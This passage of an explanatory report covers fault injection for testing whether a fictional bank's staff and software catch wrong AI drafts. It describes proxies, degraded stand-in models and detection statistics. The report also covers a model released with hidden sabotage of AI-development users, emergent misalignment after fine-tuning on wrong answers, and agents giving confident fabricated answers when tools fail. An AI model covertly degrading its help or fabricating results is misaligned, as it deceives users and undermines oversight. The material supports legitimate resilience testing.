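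Clustering can also be deliberate. In June 2026 Anthropic released a model, Fable 5, with hidden measures that made it less effective at helping people develop advanced language models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company as saying that users would not see these measures. Fortune (2026) reports that the company estimated they would affect about 0.03% of traffic and later decided to make them visible. A Russian news report, *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), adds that the hidden version lasted two days and affected fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average number of requests, at least 30% of their requests were affected. They may well have sent more than average, which would lower the percentage, but 0.03% would still greatly understate how often their requests were affected.

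The same thing could happen at the invented bank. A fault that adds three points to the error rate produces about 600 extra wrong drafts a day. If they are spread evenly, each reviewer gets 15, on all sorts of subjects. But the 600 could instead be every reply about a disputed card payment. If the bank sends those to specialists, one or two reviewers could handle them all, because 600 drafts are little more than one person's daily work. The other 38 or 39 reviewers would see nothing unusual, and the outcome would depend on whether the one or two specialists knew the right deadline.

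Suppose 2% of the bank's customers write in Portuguese, and a fault puts wrong answers in half of the replies drafted for them. The overall error rate rises by only about one percentage point, which is within the normal variation of a 400-draft sample. The bank's fault model therefore needs to state which messages the fault affects and whether it repeats the same mistake. Organisers can look for likely clusters of errors in reviewers' past corrections, although those records will miss any group whose drafts nobody has been checking properly.

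## How does a proxy alter, delay or withhold model outputs?

An application sends its requests to a fault-injecting proxy as if the proxy were the model, so nobody has to rewrite the application. The injector in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* handles each tool call in four steps: observe, decide, act and record. The same steps work for model calls.

### One request, step by step

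Suppose the invented bank wants wrong answers in 10% of its drafts and puts a proxy between its gateway and the hosted model. When a customer's message arrives, the proxy reads the conversation number and uses a fixed rule to decide whether the conversation is in the test. If it is, the proxy applies the fault to the model's answer. It then logs the original and delivered versions and sends the answer to the gateway.

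```
on each request:
    id        = conversation number
    in_test   = exercise is running and hash(secret, id) mod 10000 < 1000
    original  = answer from the model
    delivered = original
    if in_test:
        try:       delivered = apply_fault(original)
        on error:  end the exercise      # the original still goes out
    write id, in_test, original, delivered, time to the private log
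    return delivered
```

The hash function combines the secret and the conversation number into a number that looks random but stays the same for that conversation. About one conversation in ten gives a remainder below 1,000, and a new secret selects a different tenth for the next exercise. The injector for agents' tools instead uses a seeded stream of random numbers, so its decisions repeat exactly if the same calls arrive in the same order. On a busy queue the order will vary, and one extra request would shift every later decision.

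A proxy delays an answer by waiting before returning it. Dev Proxy, a testing tool from Microsoft, picks a random delay from a range the user sets. A proxy can withhold an answer by returning an error without contacting the model, or by never replying.

An imitation error should closely match the provider's real one, especially if an agent has to react to it. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested 13 open models on failed tool calls. The same error text led to different actions depending on where it appeared in the conversation and whether the failed call stayed in the history.

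The log needs protecting because it contains customers' messages and the answers to the exercise. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) strips the fault labels from its system records before anyone tries to diagnose the fault, and keeps the fault's type and location separately. Likewise, the bank's engineers should not see a field marked "injected" on their dashboards.

### Selecting whole conversations

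Randomly selecting whole conversations affects far fewer customers than randomly selecting individual messages, though selecting messages would be simpler. If each customer has one conversation and sends five messages, altering 10% of messages independently gives 41% of customers at least one altered draft, while selecting 10% of conversations affects about 10% of customers.

Selecting by message would also reveal the fault. One draft might tell a customer that she has 90 days to dispute a payment, and the next might tell her that she has 60. A reviewer who saw both would notice the contradiction, which a persistent fault would not produce. A real fault, the 2025 routing bug at Anthropic, tended to affect the same users repeatedly.

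Earlier answers can affect later ones. Woo and colleagues cite a study of very small models in which leaving a failed call in the history raised the probability of repeating it from 6% to 54%. If the bank's application feeds old drafts back to the model, an altered draft may therefore distort a later answer that the proxy did not alter. Assigning each conversation as a whole to either the test or the comparison group keeps these effects out of the comparison group. If customers often open several conversations, the bank should assign by customer instead.

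Selecting whole conversations makes the share of affected messages less predictable. A tenth of conversations won't contain exactly a tenth of messages, particularly if a few customers write constantly.

### Making the content wrong

The simplest method is to edit the answer by rule. If the invented bank's customers have 60 days to dispute a payment, the proxy can replace "60 days" with "90 days". The edit takes almost no time, and the organisers know exactly what they changed. However, the rule misses a draft that says "two months", and in one that says "60 days, so by 5 December" it changes the number of days but not the date. Reviewers can spot that mismatch without knowing the deadline, so catching it tells the bank little about whether they know it.

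A second model could rewrite the draft so that the period, the date and the surrounding sentence all agree. This adds a model call per draft and gives the organisers less control. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compares faults written by a model with faults made by fixed rules in the source code of OpenStack, a cloud-computing system. The model could use the surrounding code to produce defects that would otherwise each need a separate rule, but it sometimes made several changes at once or replaced too much of the original. A model rewriting a bank's draft could likewise introduce a new deadline, a new fee and a new tone all at once. A small program could reject any rewrite that changes more than one or two sentences, but a person would still have to confirm that the change was a mistake.

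The organisers could also add an instruction to the request so that the real model makes a mistake. The answer keeps the model's usual style, and the bank may not need new software. Kong's gateway, for example, can already insert messages at the beginning or end of a conversation. But this method leaves no original answer to log. The proxy could send each request twice, with and without the instruction, but the two answers would probably differ in wording as well as in the mistake.

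### Dev Proxy and instructed errors

Microsoft's Dev Proxy, a command-line tool that runs on a developer's own computer, simulates language-model failures by adding an instruction to the request. The feature arrived in August 2025 with Microsoft's *Dev Proxy v1.0 with new features for building robust AI-powered apps* (2025). According to Microsoft, it inserts the instruction as a message with the system role, which is normally used for standing instructions. Microsoft's *Test my app with language model failures* instead describes the tool as intercepting responses and replacing them with synthetic ones. The sample prompt on that page fits the inserted message better, because it is an instruction to a language model to simulate incorrect responses.

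Dev Proxy has 15 built-in failure types. Seven concern unreliable information: hallucination, plausible but incorrect answers, outdated information, contradictions, overgeneralisation, bias and overconfidence. Four concern mishandled requests: misreading the question, ignoring instructions, using the wrong format and relying too heavily on the earlier conversation. The other four are vagueness, circular reasoning, too much detail and too many disclaimers. Users can add their own types in a text file. If they don't choose any, Dev Proxy picks at random from all 15, so the invented bank would have to name one to know what it was testing. "Outdated information" would suit a question about a deadline the bank changed last year.

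Instructed errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. A model told to give the wrong deadline often has the right one in its input and must contradict it. Natural mistakes are more likely when a question is ambiguous or a document is missing, but an instruction can also cause mistakes in replies to easy messages, where reviewers already know the answer. The model may also hedge or hint that something is wrong. Microsoft's sample prompt includes an instruction not to correct, explain or justify the error, presumably for that reason.

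They may also be too uniform. A single instruction applied to thousands of messages could lead the model to change the first number in every draft, and reviewers would soon learn to check that number. Both concerns are inferences from how the mechanism works, and Microsoft's instructions include no comparison with natural errors. The bank could run this comparison by mixing instructed errors with real ones from its records and asking a few people outside the exercise to tell them apart. If they guess right much more than half the time, the instructed errors need to be more realistic.

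### AgentChaos and other injectors inside the application

Some tools intercept the model's answer inside the application instead of running as a separate proxy. AgentChaos, a Python package from 2026, modifies the component that sends web requests so that it can change the answer before the agent receives it, without changing the agent's own code. For each altered call, the log holds both the model's original output and what the agent received.

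AgentChaos offers six basic faults: server errors, time-outs, empty answers, truncated answers, garbled characters and the wrong format. Each can affect the text of an answer or the model's instruction to a tool. The fault may occur once, on every call, on the first three calls, or with 30% probability on each call. These options make 48 scenarios, and another 17 combine faults or vary their position, for a total of 65. One of the extra scenarios replays the previous response on the next call. The invented bank should avoid that scenario because it could put one customer's details in a reply to another.

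The developers tested AgentChaos on coding, mathematics and general-knowledge tasks. AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* gives the results by agent system and by underlying model. One of the task sets, HumanEval, consists of short programming problems. The table shows how many percentage points the faults reduced the share of HumanEval problems solved at the first attempt, averaged over the fault configurations.

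| Underlying model | MapCoder | MAD | AutoGen | EvoMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6 | 24.2 | 19.4 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.3 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.5 | 17.7 | 15.4 | 19.9 |
| Seed-1.8 | 46.8 | 19.1 | 20.0 | 20.6 |

The developers' figures contradict their conclusion that the systems rank in the same order with all four models. MapCoder always loses the most, but EvoMAC loses the least with Claude and the second most with the other three. A safer conclusion is that MapCoder's design is fragile. It passes work in sequence from a planner to a coder to a debugger, so an early fault can spoil everything after it.

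Server errors did less damage than truncated answers, because agents usually noticed the errors and tried again. Diagnosis methods identified truncation as the cause only 4.3% of the time. None of AgentChaos's six basic faults is a fluent wrong answer, so it would test the invented bank's software much better than it would test the bank's reviewers.

Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has its own fault injector. The toolkit's *Chaos Testing* describes hooks that let extra code run before and after each tool call and around each model call. One hook can cancel the model call and substitute a refusal or a blank answer, which also saves the cost of the call. Another lets the model answer and then adds invented citations or a confident claim of success. It changes only the final answer, because garbling an earlier instruction to a tool would break the agent's loop rather than test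 its resilience. The injector can also run every case without a fault, for comparison.

Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) present llmmas-otel in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*. It combines fault injection with tracing, a timed record of every step in a run. Its hooks cover model calls, tool calls and messages between agents. They delayed one model call by a second in 30 programming tasks, each repeated five times. In a small demonstration with two agents, the average run took about 1.05 seconds longer. In ChatDev, where several agents design, write and test software together, the average run took 48 seconds longer and the median run took 14 seconds longer.

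The researchers attribute the difference to a small delay cascading through many later steps. Part of the difference may be chance, because the same agents can exchange more or fewer messages from one run to the next, and the paper doesn't report how much undisturbed runs vary. The result still shows why the bank should measure the total time a message takes from start to finish and not assume that a one-second delay adds one second.

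### What can go wrong with the proxy

Applications normally encrypt their traffic to a model, so a proxy outside the application has to decrypt it first. Microsoft's *Get started with Dev Proxy* tells users to install a certificate that lets the tool decrypt traffic from their machine. Some programs ignore the computer's certificates and proxy settings. Microsoft's *Troubleshoot Dev Proxy* names Node.js, a common platform for web applications, as one that needs separate configuration for both. Without it, Node.js traffic bypasses the proxy and the exercise doesn't test the fault. Injecting the fault at the invented bank's gateway is easier, because the gateway already handles requests in readable form. A hook inside the application also avoids the problem.

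Streamed answers are harder to alter because they arrive a few words at a time, and a proxy can't correct every mention of a deadline until it has seen them all. If it holds back only the answers it will alter, the delay reveals which ones they are. It could hold back every answer, but that would slow everyone down. A short wait matters less for the bank's reviewers, who see finished drafts, than it would in a live chat. A proxy that imitates streaming badly may also add a fault of its own. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) includes a case in which a mismatch between a framework and a provider over streaming made an agent run its tools redundantly, which might lead an agent that issues refunds to issue the same one twice.

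Model servers also keep a prefix cache, separate from the gateway's stored answers, so that they don't have to reprocess the beginning of a conversation they have already handled. An instruction inserted at the start forces the server to process everything after it again. When Woo and colleagues rewrote messages near the end of real coding conversations, the server typically had to reprocess about 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Adding the instruction at the end therefore has less effect on speed and cost, although the position may also change how the model follows it.

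Instructing a hosted model to produce false financial advice might break the provider's terms or trigger its checks for misuse, so the bank should ask the provider first. Editing answers after they arrive avoids sending a suspicious request, but the terms may also cover what customers do with answers.

Finally, the proxy can fail. It handles all 20,000 messages, including the 90% that are not in the test, so a crash could stop the whole service. Microsoft warns that closing Dev Proxy's window without stopping it properly may leave the computer sending traffic to a proxy that is no longer running. The pseudocode sends the original answer if the fault code fails, but it can't do that if the whole proxy is down, so the gateway needs to be able to switch automatically to a direct route to the model.

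Before injecting any failures, the bank should run the proxy with a null fault, which passes every answer through unchanged. In the developers' tests of the tool-call injector, 18 comparisons showed no statistically significant difference between runs with a null fault and runs without the proxy.

### The realised dose

The intended dose is the share of messages in which organisers plan to put a fault. The realised dose, which is often smaller, is the share of all messages that reach the people or software under test with the fault still in them.

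Suppose the invented bank plans wrong answers to 10% of a day's 20,000 messages and has a second model write them. The second model fails to introduce a serious mistake in a fifth of the selected drafts. The bank's application then checks each draft, rejects a quarter of the wrong ones and asks the bank's own model for replacements. Assume the proxy leaves these retries alone, as Strands Agents does with one of its malformed-output faults, so the new drafts are correct. A filter that compares fees and deadlines with the bank's policies then blocks a third of the remaining wrong drafts. The table leaves out the bank's ordinary mistakes.

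| Stage | Wrong drafts remaining | Share of all messages |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy selects messages | 2,000 planned | 10% |
| The second model rewrites them | 1,600 | 8% |
| The application checks and retries | 1,200 | 6% |
| The filter blocks some drafts | 800 | 4% |

Reviewers in the "10%" exercise get a realised dose of 4%, so each sees about 20 injected mistakes in the day instead of 50. Gaikwad would discard the trial because the dose missed its intended size by more than a tenth.

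Suppose the reviewers catch 400 wrong drafts. Organisers who divide by the planned 2,000 will report that the reviewers caught 20%, even though the reviewers caught half of the 800 wrong drafts they saw. The bank as a whole caught three quarters of the 1,600 drafts that were actually wrong, because the check, the filter and the reviewers each caught 400.

The pseudocode would produce a different result because it also alters retries. If the 400 rejected drafts failed the check every time, staff would have to write those replies by hand, which would take about 33 hours at five minutes each. A persistent fault would cause this extra work, but the exercise would not show it if the injector did not alter retries.

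Raising the intended dose to 25% would bring the realised dose back to 10%, but only if each stage kept removing the same proportion. It would also send far more bad drafts to the filter, which might set off an alarm before the reviewers noticed anything. The surviving mistakes are not a representative sample of those injected, because the software has already removed the ones it detects easily.

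A planned fault may never occur. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, no fault occurred in 55 of the 450 runs meant to have one, and in at least 17 of those the agent never called a tool. Leaving out all 55 raised the measured fall in task scores from 60% to 67%. The code repository for IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos* describes a check that drops such tasks from the evaluation. This gives a better estimate of a fault's effect when it occurs, but it excludes runs in which the agent avoided the fault by working differently, so organisers should report results with and without these runs.

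The software that receives a fault from the proxy may also change its form before anyone sees it. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) examines 12 reports of models returning nothing. Four led to a crash and three to a silent error, depending on how the surrounding software handled the empty response. The proxy's log records only what left the proxy, so the bank also has to save each draft as it appeared on its reviewers' screens.

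## How is a degraded substitute model made and calibrated?

A degraded stand-in makes its own mistakes, so organisers don't have to prepare a wrong answer for each message. At the invented bank, the gateway would send selected conversations to the stand-in and the rest to the normal model. The organisers would have less control than with a proxy that edits drafts. The proxy records what it changed, but the organisers know only the stand-in's error rate, and somebody has to read its drafts to find the mistakes. To keep wrong drafts from reaching customers, the bank would therefore have to hold back or check every draft the stand-in writes.

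### Six ways to make a model worse

The right method depends partly on whether the organisation has the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Providers of closed models keep these private. The table's descriptions of errors are partly inferred from how each method works, and those for random noise and stale documents are entirely inferred.

| Method | Likely errors | How finely organisers can set it | How quickly they can undo it | Can a closed model's customer do it? |
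|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller or older model | Missed instructions, weak reasoning, outdated facts | One step per available model | Seconds, by changing the route | Yes, if the provider still offers one |
| Heavier quantization | Scattered mistakes, then incoherence | A few steps, some with almost no effect | Seconds, if both versions are running | No |
| Altered sampling | Odd wording, and answers that vary between attempts | Continuously | From the next request | Only if the provider exposes the settings |
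| Noise in weights or activations | Scattered mistakes, then nonsense | Continuously, with unpredictable effects | From the next request, or after reloading the weights | No |
| Stale or missing documents | Outdated or invented facts on chosen subjects | Document by document | Once the right documents are back and stored answers cleared | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on wrong answers | The mistakes in the training examples, and perhaps quite different ones | By the choice and share of wrong examples, with new training each time | Seconds, by changing the route | Sometimes |

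A smaller model is the easiest choice, but it should not be the bank's own fallback. Otherwise, staff who notice the problem and switch to the fallback will get the same bad drafts.

Quantization stores weights with fewer bits, usually to save memory. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) quantized four small open models at levels from eight bits down to two. On a set of school science questions, Llama 3.2 3B scored 62.8% at eight bits, 60.4% at three and 54.2% at two. No setting would have given organisers a five-point drop. A larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, lost only 1.4 points between eight bits and two. Compared with their unquantized versions, one model loses 11 points at eight bits and another gains 10. This probably reflects a difference in measurement, so it is safer to compare the quantized versions only with one another.

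The software that runs a quantized model can lower its scores more than the quantization does. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested a four-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B that scored 18% where the original scored 57%. They suspected a bug in the serving software because the drop was much smaller when they spot-checked the model in another program. Organisers should therefore test a substitute model on the software that will run it during the exercise.

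Sampling settings control how a model picks each word from the likely candidates. Raising one of these settings, the temperature, makes less likely words more common. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) report in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that in March 2025 Cohere gave customers full control of such settings, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave partial control. A higher temperature makes answers less stable but not necessarily worse, so a reviewer who asks for a second draft may get a correct one.

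Anyone who has a model's weights can degrade it by adding random noise to them or to the activations, the intermediate values the model computes while it handles a message. But too strong a change can make its answers incoherent. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI added a chosen pattern to GPT-4o's activations and had to cap its strength to keep incoherent answers to 10% or fewer. Random noise would probably produce nonsense at a lower strength, because nothing directs it towards plausible mistakes.

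Organisers can also make a model's answers worse by altering the documents it reads. Many applications search a company's own documents and paste the relevant passages into the request. The invented bank could replace its page on card disputes with an old version that gives a 90-day deadline. The drafts would keep their usual tone, length and speed, and all the injected mistakes would concern one subject. However, the organisers must change only the copy that the model receives, because reviewers who check the deadline on the altered page will conclude that it is correct. Removing the page is less predictable, since the model may invent a deadline or sensibly tell the customer that it doesn't know.

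When the method of degrading a model is coarse, routing only some conversations to the stand-in can give finer control over the overall error rate. Suppose the stand-in makes serious mistakes in 14% of drafts and the bank's normal model makes them in 2%. Sending the stand-in a quarter of all conversations raises the overall rate to 5%. The customers in that quarter still face a 14% error rate, so this does not imitate a fault that gives everyone a 5% rate.

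### Measuring how much worse the stand-in is

To calibrate a stand-in, organisers measure how much worse it is than the model it replaces and adjust it until the difference matches their fault model. Kübler and colleagues at Amazon give both models the same items and compare the results item by item. If organisers instead graded a separate sample of drafts from each model and compared the averages, one sample might contain harder messages.

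Only items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which model is better. Such an item, called a flip, is a loss if only the normal model is right and a gain if only the stand-in is right. If the models are equally good, each flip is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like a coin toss. The researchers therefore count the losses and calculate how likely a fair coin, tossed once per flip, would be to land heads at least that many times. This is a one-sided version of a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947.

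Kübler and colleagues changed Llama 3.1 8B to keep some of its intermediate results in eight bits, then compared it with the original on 25,282 questions. About 9% of answers switched between right and wrong, and accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points. That means roughly 1,240 answers became wrong and 1,040 became right. If both kinds of switch were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about twice in 100,000 attempts. A different eight-bit version switched almost as many answers, 8.7%, but nearly equal numbers became wrong and right, so there was no evidence that it was worse than the original.

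Some answers flip even when the model hasn't been degraded. Rerunning the original model flipped 1.3% of answers, and changes that should in theory make no difference, such as using different hardware, flipped up to 2.8%. The invented bank should therefore compare its normal model with itself before comparing it with the stand-in.

The number of items needed, N, depends on the share that flip, p, and on the accuracy drop, δ. For an 80% chance of detecting a real drop with a one-sided 5% test, the approximation is:

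**N = (1.645 + 0.842)² × p / δ²**

Kübler and colleagues' result implies that the chance of detection depends on δ × √(N/p), the drop divided by its typical random error. An alarm threshold of 1.645 typical errors limits false alarms to 5%. The true drop must be another 0.842 typical errors above the threshold for 80% of samples to trigger the alarm.

If 10% of items flip, the formula gives about 690 items for a three-point drop in accuracy and about 6,200 for a one-point drop, because a drop one-third as large requires nine times as many items. For the same drop, more flips also require more items, because the extra gains and losses cancel out and add only noise.

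The bank would have fewer flips than that. Only 2% of its normal drafts contain a serious mistake, so the stand-in can produce gains on at most 2% of messages. Suppose it turns 4% of drafts from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right. The drop is three percentage points, the flip rate is 5%, and the formula gives about 340 messages. The approximation is rough with so few flips, so 400 would be safer. With 400 messages, the bank would expect 16 losses and four gains, and a fair coin gives 16 or more heads in 20 tosses only about 0.6% of the time. Grading both drafts of all 400 messages would take 40 hours at three minutes per draft.

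Those 40 hours of grading would show that the stand-in is worse, but not precisely by how much. The 95% range around the measured three points would run from about 0.8 to 5.2. To narrow it to half a point either way, the bank would have to grade about 7,500 pairs of drafts, which would take 750 hours. In practice, organizers will have to accept a rough level of degradation and count the actual mistakes after the exercise.

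The bank can save work by leaving out messages whose answers rarely flip. Kübler and colleagues ran one model ten times on 12,032 questions at a temperature of 0.3, which they chose because it flipped about a fifth of the answers each time. The answers to 5,604 questions never flipped. Removing these questions left little more than half the set, which still contained about 86% of the flips that a four-bit version caused. The shorter set exaggerates the drop because it leaves out so many questions on which the models agree, so the bank would have to convert the result back to its full range of messages.

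### Why equal accuracy is not equal behaviour

Two models with the same accuracy may answer different questions correctly. Rababah and colleagues point out that if each model answers 60% of questions correctly, the share that both answer correctly could be anything from 20% to 60%. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reports that compressed models could flip 5% or more of their answers, and as many as 13.6%, when accuracy had usually moved by two points or less. Kübler and colleagues object to using flips alone as a sign of degradation, since flips also occur on reruns. They also show, with their own test, that an accuracy drop of less than two points can be real. Even if the two models have equal error rates, one model's mistakes could be concentrated in one subject, such as mortgages, so the invented bank should compare the models by subject before the exercise starts.

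Style can also reveal a stand-in before anyone finds a mistake. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which trained software told different models' writing apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in the same family about 80% of the time. When they tried to tell original models from eight-bit versions, accuracy stayed close to 50%, no better than guessing. These experiments didn't test human reviewers, but someone who reads 500 drafts a day would easily notice a new greeting or a sudden increase in bullet points. A stand-in from the same family is therefore harder to detect than one from a competitor. The organisers may also have to add a short delay if the stand-in answers faster than the original, and keep its name out of the logs that engineers can see.

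Customers can't normally see which model a service is running, so researchers have developed tests to detect this kind of swap. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a study of unofficial resellers in which a service sold as GPT-5 appeared to be running GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Secret substitution is therefore a real fault, and a bank might want to rehearse it for its own sake.

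The tests need different kinds of access:

- *Model Equality Testing* (2024) collects answers from a service and from a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether both sets could have come from the same source. It needs only the text. But Cai and colleagues found that this approach detected quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time.
- The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) is meant for services that run open models. *DiFR* (2025) explains that, for each prompt, the auditor compares one answer from the service with about 100 from a local copy and ranks it by the local model's probabilities. If the models are the same, the ranks spread out evenly.
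- Zhang and colleagues ask a service for random digits, since each model has its own biases when it tries to be random. Their method detected a swap affecting 30% of requests 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases, for pairs of models that a pilot had shown to be different enough.

If the invented bank runs such a test, an alarm may go off within minutes while every reviewer is still approving wrong deadlines. The bank would have detected the substitution but not the wrong answers. Under its fault model, only an alarm or report that identifies wrong content counts as detection, so the organisers should record this alarm separately.

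### Fine-tuning on wrong answers can have wider effects

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of examples, and would let the bank choose the exact mistakes its stand-in makes. Some customers of closed models can fine-tune them. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two OpenAI models on harmful examples through the company's ordinary service for outside developers. This doesn't establish that a provider's rules would let a bank do the same.

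The danger is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad outputs makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained GPT-4o on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick cash. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the broad effect largely disappeared in a control experiment where researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

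Later experiments come closer to what a bank would do. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 wrong answers, each set from a single field such as health, law or personal finance. Every set produced broad misalignment, while correct answers in the same fields did not. After training on bad car maintenance advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked how to make money quickly. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones, which is a problem for exercise organisers because they need subtle errors. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports rates above 40% for a much smaller model, OLMo 3 7B, after training on wrong advice about cars, careers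 or education.

A bank shouldn't expect 40% of its drafts to be harmful, because researchers in this field often choose questions that invite bad behaviour. The effect of fine-tuning also varies widely between models. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful data sets and scored the change from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible). Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear link to model size. Qwen3.8-27B may have changed so little only because the training method left much of its unusual design untouched. Coherence also fell by up to 26 percentage points, which would make a stand-in easier to spot. Each combination of model and data set had only one training run, so chance could account for some of the differences.

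Researchers disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues argue that training on wrong answers strengthens a malicious or sarcastic character that the model learned from its original training text. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject that explanation and treat the effect as ordinary generalisation. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, they found that answers tended to be more harmful when the question was more like the training examples (the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73). Rewriting the same material in another format, such as turning advice into code, cut the misalignment rate by about half. If they are right, the invented bank faces a higher risk of harmful answers, because it would train its stand-in on customer messages and then use it to answer customer messages.

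Adding correct examples does not reliably solve the problem. Wang and colleagues saw misalignment once a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but for code, only once three quarters were. They repaired a misaligned model almost completely with only 120 examples of secure code. However, Dubiński and colleagues found that such results can depend on the test. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture containing 20% insecure code, and it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when they asked it to format them like code. Some misalignment of this kind appeared even with 5% insecure code, and some remained after further training on 10,000 harmless examples.

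If a bank fine-tunes a stand-in on a few wrong drafts among many right ones, the stand-in could therefore pass a general safety test and still write harmful replies to real customers. The bank would have to test the stand-in on the bank's own past messages and keep it away from any tool that can move money. After the exercise, the bank should delete the model, because retraining might not make it safe. None of these experiments trained a model on a single wrong deadline, so the risk from such a narrow change is unknown. The invented bank doesn't need to take that risk, because an outdated policy page produces the same mistake without any training.

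## Do software and staff notice injected errors?

Software usually reacts when an injected error produces an error message, but often accepts a wrong answer that looks normal. In experiments that planted wrong AI advice, even experienced professionals often followed it. Most of the evidence on software comes from AI agents doing test tasks, and most of the evidence on staff comes from medicine, so the invented bank can't take its own detection rate from either.

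### Messages between agents

*When Messages Go Wrong* reports more than 29,000 runs in which several agents passed work to one another on one of 100 tasks, such as searching a shopping site or repairing software. The researchers dropped, delayed, shortened or altered some of the agents' messages. About 80% of the 15,882 faults that took effect ended in a failed task.

Of 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, meaning the run continued with no immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing, 26.3% when the message's meaning had changed, and zero when the last message, which hands over the evidence, never arrived. The next agent can still read and use a message that lacks three fields, but it has nothing to work on if the message is lost.

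The 76.2% figure depends partly on what counts as failure. The researchers describe one run that produced the correct final answer but counted as a failure because required evidence was lost along the way and the checking agent accepted the message without it. An organisation that cares only about the final answer would count fewer silent failures.

The arrangement of the agents strongly affected how often they completed tasks despite the faults. In the sequential arrangement, a worker's findings go through a verifier to the agent that makes the final decision. The "flat" arrangement also sends the findings straight to the final agent. Flat systems completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for sequential systems and 3.2% for systems run by a supervisor. Switching to the flat arrangement fixed between 19.3% and 27.0% of failed runs, while changing the model fixed at most 4.5%.

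The second route helps only if the fault occurs after the routes split. When the last message was lost, flat systems succeeded 66.5 percentage points more often than sequential ones. When the fault came earlier, the difference was less than one point. Five of the six faults in the main experiment affected the last message, so a mix with more early faults would have given flat systems a much smaller lead. Flat systems also did little to prevent silent failures, which ended 16.6% of their runs and 17.6% of comparable sequential runs.

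The researchers injected all these faults into messages between agents and did not alter the model's own requests and responses, so the invented bank cannot use their figures to predict how its application would handle a wrong draft from the hosted model. The principle of a second route probably does apply. If the reviewers' screen showed the card-dispute deadline directly from the bank's policy database, next to the draft, reviewers would have a source that the fault had not affected.

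### Agents whose tools return wrong values

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) compared visible and invisible faults in the same tasks. Six models worked through 24 tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, in 1,920 trials with at most one fault each. Three kinds of fault produced an error message: a time-out, a missing tool and a renamed setting. The fourth changed a value without changing its form, for example by raising or lowering a number by 20 to 60%.

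Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and in 58.8% of trials with an altered value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked properly. If false reports were just as common when a value was altered, the agents noticed only about 44% of the altered values (the 32-point difference divided by the remaining 73.2%). The bank would need the same correction for its reviewers, because some of them will question a wrong draft for reasons unrelated to the mistake.

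Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, examined what agents told users at the end of a run. They ran four agents on tasks with real files and databases, and scheduled a fault in 2,100 runs. The weakest agent answered correctly in 18.9% of these runs and the best in 67.6%. Depending on the agent, between 5.5% and 25.9% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer.

The type of fault mattered more than the model. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer, compared with 15.3% when the operating system refused to open a file. In 78.1% of the runs with a refused file, the agent gave no result or admitted that it couldn't get one. One agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When a tool returned partial or garbled data, agents rarely checked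 it by asking again, and in 554 of the 609 runs they repeated the request at most once.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning helps, but they changed and measured different things. Kaynar and colleagues found that confident wrong answers rose by 8.3 points when they stopped agents from reasoning step by step. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary versions from the same families and found that the reasoning models' detection rate was 9.3 points lower. Kraishan judged detection from what an agent wrote after the fault, so an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it counted as missing it. That may have affected reasoning models more. With only three pairs of models, it would be rash to choose either type for a bank.

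In Kraishan's study, adding an instruction to check every tool result barely changed how often the two models that received it detected errors. Kaynar and colleagues had more success with a second program that compared the figures in an answer with the tools' outputs and redid any sums. Together with supervision during the run, it cut confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. An early version of the program had instead asked a language model whether the answer was made up. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 of right ones.

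Checking an answer against its source can't reveal that the source is wrong, so a draft based on an outdated policy page would pass. The invented bank would need to check the draft against a separate, trusted record.

### Recovery rates can look reassuring

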